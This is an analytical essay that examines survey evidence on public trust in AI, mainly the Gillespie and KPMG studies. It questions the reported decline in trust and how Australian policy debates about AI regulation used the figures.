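| Brazil | 56% | 55% | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Australia | 34% | 36% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Finland | 16% | 25% | 3.4 | 3.4 |

People could also have formed firmer opinions after ChatGPT's release, which would shrink the middle group without any change in scoring, and the data do not exclude this. But in the 2025 report the team recalculated its 2022 results for reliance and found that 52% had been willing to rely on AI, while the same survey's headline figure was 39%. Reliance is only one part of trust, and the recalculation left out two use cases, but those differences seem too small to explain the 13-point gap.

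### The like-for-like comparison

To measure change, the team limited its comparison to the 17 countries included in both surveys, the three use cases that both surveys covered (AI in general, healthcare and human resources), and questions that were the same or similar in both years.

| 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 | Change by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% | Down in 12 |
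| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% | Down in 13 |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% | Up in 15 |
| Think benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 41% | Down in 15 |
| Think regulation is needed | 71% | 71% | No overall change |

The largest falls in reliance were in Japan, from 43% to 21%, and Brazil, from 67% to 53%. In Brazil, the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks also fell, from 71% to 44%. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because several related measures moved in the same direction in most of the countries.

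The samples were independent, so the surveys form a repeated cross-section. As Gillespie and colleagues note, they can show general trends but not how individuals changed. A change of panel supplier could also produce a false trend if Dynata's members are warier of AI than those Qualtrics recruited. The two sets of panels look alike in several respects. Social media use was 88% in both years, average self-rated knowledge of AI did not change, and about 87% of the Indian sample had a degree, compared with 89% in 2022. Their members could still differ in their attitudes to AI.

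If answers follow a bell curve, the fall from 52% to 43% is a shift of about 0.23 standard deviations, almost exactly the size of the rise in trust that the team measured in five countries between 2020 and 2022. The shift accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers, and elsewhere in the report the team ignores differences that account for less than 3%. Gillespie and colleagues relaxed this rule for trends because small changes can matter across a whole population. This is reasonable, since a nine-point fall would represent millions of people in a large country. The fall is still small compared with differences between countries, such as the one between India and Finland, which is several times larger.

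Two errors in the report slightly exaggerate the trend. The text gives the 2022 mean for worry as 2.4 on a 5-point scale, but the country figures in the appendix average 2.6, so the rise to 3.0 was smaller than the text implies. The text also says that assurance mechanisms became more important for trust in all 17 countries, but the appendix shows a rise in 16 and a fall in Brazil, from 5.9 to 5.6 on a 7-point scale.

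### Reliance fell, but information sharing may not have

The heading "Trust in AI systems has decreased over time" is broader than the published trend data beneath it, which cover reliance and perceived trustworthiness but not information sharing.

The country averages suggest that information sharing fell less than reliance, and may even have risen. Across the 17 countries, average reliance fell from 4.3 to 4.0, while average overall trust, which also includes information sharing, fell only from about 4.1 to 4.0. This is only a rough inference, because the overall trust figures cover different use cases in the two years, and the team also changed some of the questions.

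In 2020 Australians were less willing to give AI their data than to rely on its output, but by 2024 people across the 47 countries were more willing to share information than to rely on the output. Chatbot users may have grown used to sharing their questions and documents while becoming more doubtful about the answers.

### Did experience of AI lower trust?

Gillespie and colleagues write that the fall "likely reflects" greater use of AI, especially general-purpose generative AI tools. They suggest that people who used these tools discovered their limitations, including their tendency to produce false statements (hallucinations), and became more careful about relying on them. They call the decline in trust at work a "healthy recalibration".

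The survey does not test this explanation, and some of its results do not fit it well. The trend excludes the generative AI use case, which the team had not asked about in 2022. Two-thirds of the respondents included in the trend were asked about AI in healthcare or human resources. The explanation therefore also assumes that disappointment with chatbots spread to systems that help doctors diagnose disease or managers choose staff, which is possible, especially if people think of all AI as one technology.

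People who use AI more often also trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48. This gives no support to the explanation that experience makes people cautious, but it does not refute it either. People who trust AI are more likely to start using it, and they could become warier with use while still trusting it more than non-users do.

The appendix lists the rise in employees' use of AI and the fall in reliance for each of the 17 countries, and the correlation between the two is almost exactly zero. If greater use lowered trust, reliance should have fallen most where use rose most. Japan had the largest fall in reliance, 0.7 points, although use among its employees rose only from 49% to 51%. In South Korea, use rose from 51% to 67% and reliance did not fall. This comparison is rough because it has only 17 data points, the team changed the question about use between surveys, and it compares employees'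 use with the attitudes of all adults. But it suggests that something other than personal use, such as news coverage of AI's risks, may have played a large part in the fall.

The team could examine this further with data it already has by comparing the change in reliance among employees who used AI with the change among those who did not. The American results suggest that the comparison might not support the team's account. Employees' use of AI rose more in the United States than in any of the other 16 countries, from 37% to 66%, yet their average trust in AI at work was 4.1 in 2022 and 4.2 in 2024.

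## How the findings were used in policy debate

In Australia, survey evidence about trust has mainly been used to argue that few people trust AI, that their distrust slows adoption, and that better regulation would raise both trust and adoption. The federal government used this argument in 2023 and 2024 while it considered new rules for AI. It dropped the rules at the end of 2025.

### From KPMG's submission to the guardrails proposal

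The Australian government opened a consultation on "safe and responsible AI" in June 2023. Its discussion paper attributed Australia's relatively low adoption of AI partly to low public trust, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee report. Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023) described the goal as building trust through "appropriate safeguards".

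KPMG Australia's August submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), made the clearest use of the surveys in this debate. The firm cited the finding that only two in five people thought current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI use safe. It argued that without an appropriate legal framework, low trust would persist and AI would probably not reach its full potential. Two in five was the average for 17 countries, and the Australian figure was slightly lower, at 35%.

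Press coverage made KPMG's support for an independent regulator sound firmer than it was in KPMG's submission to the government. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* reported that the 2023 survey report called for one, and quoted the KPMG partner James Mabbott as saying that the public expected it. The submission, which Mabbott co-signed, asked the government to identify "a leading regulatory body" to develop and enforce AI law, a role that an existing regulator could fill. KPMG also suggested a federal commissioner to support regulators and businesses. It wanted new rules to build on privacy, discrimination and consumer law, and warned that complex regulation could drive out innovation. Its 16 recommendations included certification and auditing, from which a firm like KPMG could profit.

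Gillespie has supported stronger regulation more consistently. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* quoted her as saying in 2025 that people's mixed experience of AI was fuelling "a public mandate for stronger regulation and governance". The word "mandate" goes somewhat further than the data. In the Australian results that Gillespie and colleagues published, 77% agreed that AI regulation is necessary, but that doesn't show which rules people would support or what trade-offs they would accept.

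In January 2024 the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) listed low trust as a barrier to adoption, alongside a lack of skills, inadequate IT infrastructure, financial barriers and regulatory uncertainty. It also called low trust "a handbrake on business adoption", a line quoted by Campbell (2024) in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response*. Higgins and Pettigrove highlighted another figure, that only one-third of Australians thought there were adequate guardrails for AI, which probably comes from the University of Queensland's 35%.

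In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, which set out ten obligations for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability. The department wrote that low trust "is slowing adoption by businesses and organisations", but gave no source. It said effective guardrails would be critical to building the trust needed for broader adoption.

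The department cited a survey by Saeri, Noetel and Graham for its next claim, that the community expects governments to make AI safe. Their survey is easy to mistake for one of Gillespie's because they also worked at the University of Queensland. The Senate committee seems to have received evidence from the same survey. The advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy told the committee that mandatory audits of AI before release were the second most popular priority among respondents to a University of Queensland survey. Respondents had to choose among priorities, so their answers are better evidence of what people want most than answers to Gillespie's questions, where people could agree with everything.

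### What the government decided

The Senate committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI, as iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. But the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, advised in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, and named the guardrails proposal as an example of what to avoid.

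The Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing law. In *Government light touch regulation*, a 2026 article for the Centre for Future Work, a labour research institute, Macdonald writes that the government had dropped the guardrails altogether after significant pressure from business groups, and that the plan contains no new regulation. The government has created an AI Safety Institute, which gives technical advice but has no power to regulate. The government restated the plan on 1 April 2026 in its formal reply to the Senate committee. The plan's third goal, to keep Australians safe, includes "legislative and regulatory frameworks that mitigate AI harms".

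The Productivity Commission argued that relying on existing law would build trust in the community. Macdonald used the 2025 survey to argue the reverse, citing its finding that 56% of Australians disagreed that current AI regulation is adequate, compared with an average of 38% across all the countries surveyed.

KPMG has used the results similarly in the United States, reporting that 85% of American consumers want laws and policies against AI-generated misinformation. A KPMG spokesperson concluded that they "see the value in guardrails and accountability". Like the global 87%, the American figure may be weaker evidence of support for legislation than it appears.

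### Is trust in AI low?

The argument from trust to regulation has four steps:

1. Trust in AI is low.
2. Low trust holds back adoption.
3. People trust AI more when they think it is well regulated.
4. New regulation would therefore increase adoption.

Separate surveys found that most Australians were uneasy about AI. In early 2024, UNSW BusinessThink's *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?* cited an Ipsos poll of 31 countries in which Australians were the most nervous about AI, at 69%. Gillespie and colleagues later found that 62% of Australians were worried about it. The findings on jobs were also similar. Ipsos found that 20% of Australians thought AI would improve the job market, and the University of Queensland reported in 2023 that about a quarter thought it would create more jobs than it eliminated.

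Only 23% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that they were nervous about AI, but only 21% told Gillespie's team in 2024 that they were willing to rely on it. People can be calm about a technology and still not want to depend on it, so a poll about nervousness cannot be used to measure trust.

The claim that trust is low across the world is harder to support. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reported that more than half of people globally are "unwilling to trust AI". Like the 72% announced in 2021, this figure includes neutral answers, and without them it falls to 35%.

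### Has low trust slowed adoption?

The surveys themselves cast doubt on the second step, because people's use of AI rose between 2022 and 2024 while their willingness to rely on it fell. Half of Australians told Gillespie's team that they used AI regularly, but only 36% were willing to trust it. Macdonald, who supports regulation, concedes that low trust has not made Australians slow to use AI. She cites a more recent survey that found 58% of people over 14 had used AI in the previous month.

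Business adoption, the government's main concern, does not look especially slow either. According to figures the Productivity Commission cites, 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023 and another 23% planned to within a year. Three months later, the government's discussion paper described adoption as relatively low. Both could be right, since other countries might have been further ahead and estimates depend heavily on what counts as adoption. But by these figures, only 9% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, so distrust cannot have put many businesses off AI entirely.

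This evidence rules out the strong claim that people will not use AI unless they trust it. Adoption could still have been faster if trust had been higher, and people who trust AI more use it more. Trust probably also matters more for some uses than for others. Someone can try a chatbot for free and ignore a bad answer, while a patient has no easy way to check an AI system's diagnosis. A hospital might therefore delay a project that an advertising agency would start immediately. To find out, researchers would have to ask organisations why they postponed or cancelled AI projects, whereas Gillespie's team surveyed the public.

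### Would regulation raise trust?

The third step relies on the driver model, which does not establish cause and effect. Even if belief in safeguards produces trust, a government controls the safeguards, not what people believe about them.

Public satisfaction with AI safeguards can differ widely from the quality of a country's AI governance. In the 2023 survey, people in India and China were the most satisfied with their safeguards, although both countries rank low on AI governance, according to the survey report. India is the better example of this gap, because Chinese respondents may have had some reason for their confidence. China has issued binding rules on AI since 2021, and the Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre told the Senate inquiry that these rules were among the most significant of any major power.

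In Australia, 90% of people know of no law, regulation or policy on AI, although privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law all apply to it. A new law could easily go unnoticed too. A rough calculation shows how much this matters, even on the generous assumption that the links in the driver model are fully causal. Suppose 20% of Australians hear of a new law, twice the share who now know of any, and their view of institutions improves by half a standard deviation. The average for the whole population then rises by

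0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 standard deviations.

In the 2025 model the total link from institutional beliefs to acceptance is 0.44, so average acceptance rises by

0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044 standard deviations.

If acceptance follows a bell curve, this would raise the share of Australians who accept AI from 49% to about 51%.

Regulation can also increase trust among people who have never heard of it. Most shoppers trust the food they buy without knowing any food safety law, because the food rarely makes them ill. The Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, made a similar comparison in its evidence to the Senate inquiry. It proposed an audit body that would hold AI companies to their claims about their products. If such a body reduced failures, trust might grow over several years. This seems the most plausible way for regulation to increase trust, and a survey taken soon after a law passes,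 as with the EU's AI Act, would be too early to measure the effect.

The Productivity Commission's claim that existing law will reassure Australians is no better supported. Only 30% of Australians think current safeguards are adequate, which casts some doubt on the claim. The others might be satisfied if they knew what the law already covers, or they might be right that it covers too little. The survey cannot show which is true, because nine in ten respondents know of no law that applies to AI.

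### Regulation as protection

People may want regulation to protect them, whether or not it increases adoption. The harms that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed in 2024 included the arrest of a man whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified, and an Amazon recruitment program that favoured men. Preventing a wrongful arrest is justified even if it does not increase the adoption of AI.

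In January 2024, industry minister Ed Husic stressed in his statement *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that Australians want stronger protections. In 2025, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney told the Productivity Commission that addressing harms should be central to Australia's response.

Protecting people from harm is a stronger reason to regulate AI than encouraging adoption, because the adoption argument weakens whenever use grows without new rules. Evidence could also settle a dispute about protection. The Productivity Commission would accept AI-specific rules where existing law could not deal with a harm even if amended. The department thought it had found such gaps. For example, many laws assume that a human made the decision, and people harmed by an opaque system may struggle to prove what happened. Lawyers can investigate whether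 existing law can cover these cases, but a survey of public trust adds little to that work.

### Education, promotion and deserved trust

The documents that called for regulation often also took low trust as a sign that the public needs to hear more about AI. The government wrote in its interim response that highlighting AI's benefits "will boost community confidence". KPMG recommended public education campaigns to increase awareness, trust and understanding of AI, including the laws that already apply to it.

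Gillespie and colleagues found that only 24% of Australians had any training or education in AI, but teaching more of them might not do much for trust. Knowledge is a weak predictor in the driver model, and Finns are both well informed and distrustful. Australians were also the least interested of all 47 countries in learning more about AI, so an education campaign would struggle to reach the people it was meant for. Advertising the benefits is difficult for a different reason, since 65% of Australians already expect them but only 30% think they outweigh the risks. Teaching people about existing law looks more promising, since so few know of any, but it would reassure them only if they found the law adequate.

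A deeper objection to regulation or education meant to raise trust is that trust is useful only where the AI system deserves it. Among Australian employees who use AI at work, 57% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy and 59% had made mistakes because of AI. At least some of them probably trusted it too much. A campaign or a lenient certification scheme that raised their trust without making the systems more accurate would lead to more mistakes.

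On this view, governments should try to make AI reliable and help people recognize when it isn't. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of success. For example, a law requiring companies to publish how often their systems fail would probably lower trust in the worst systems, but the public would be better off.
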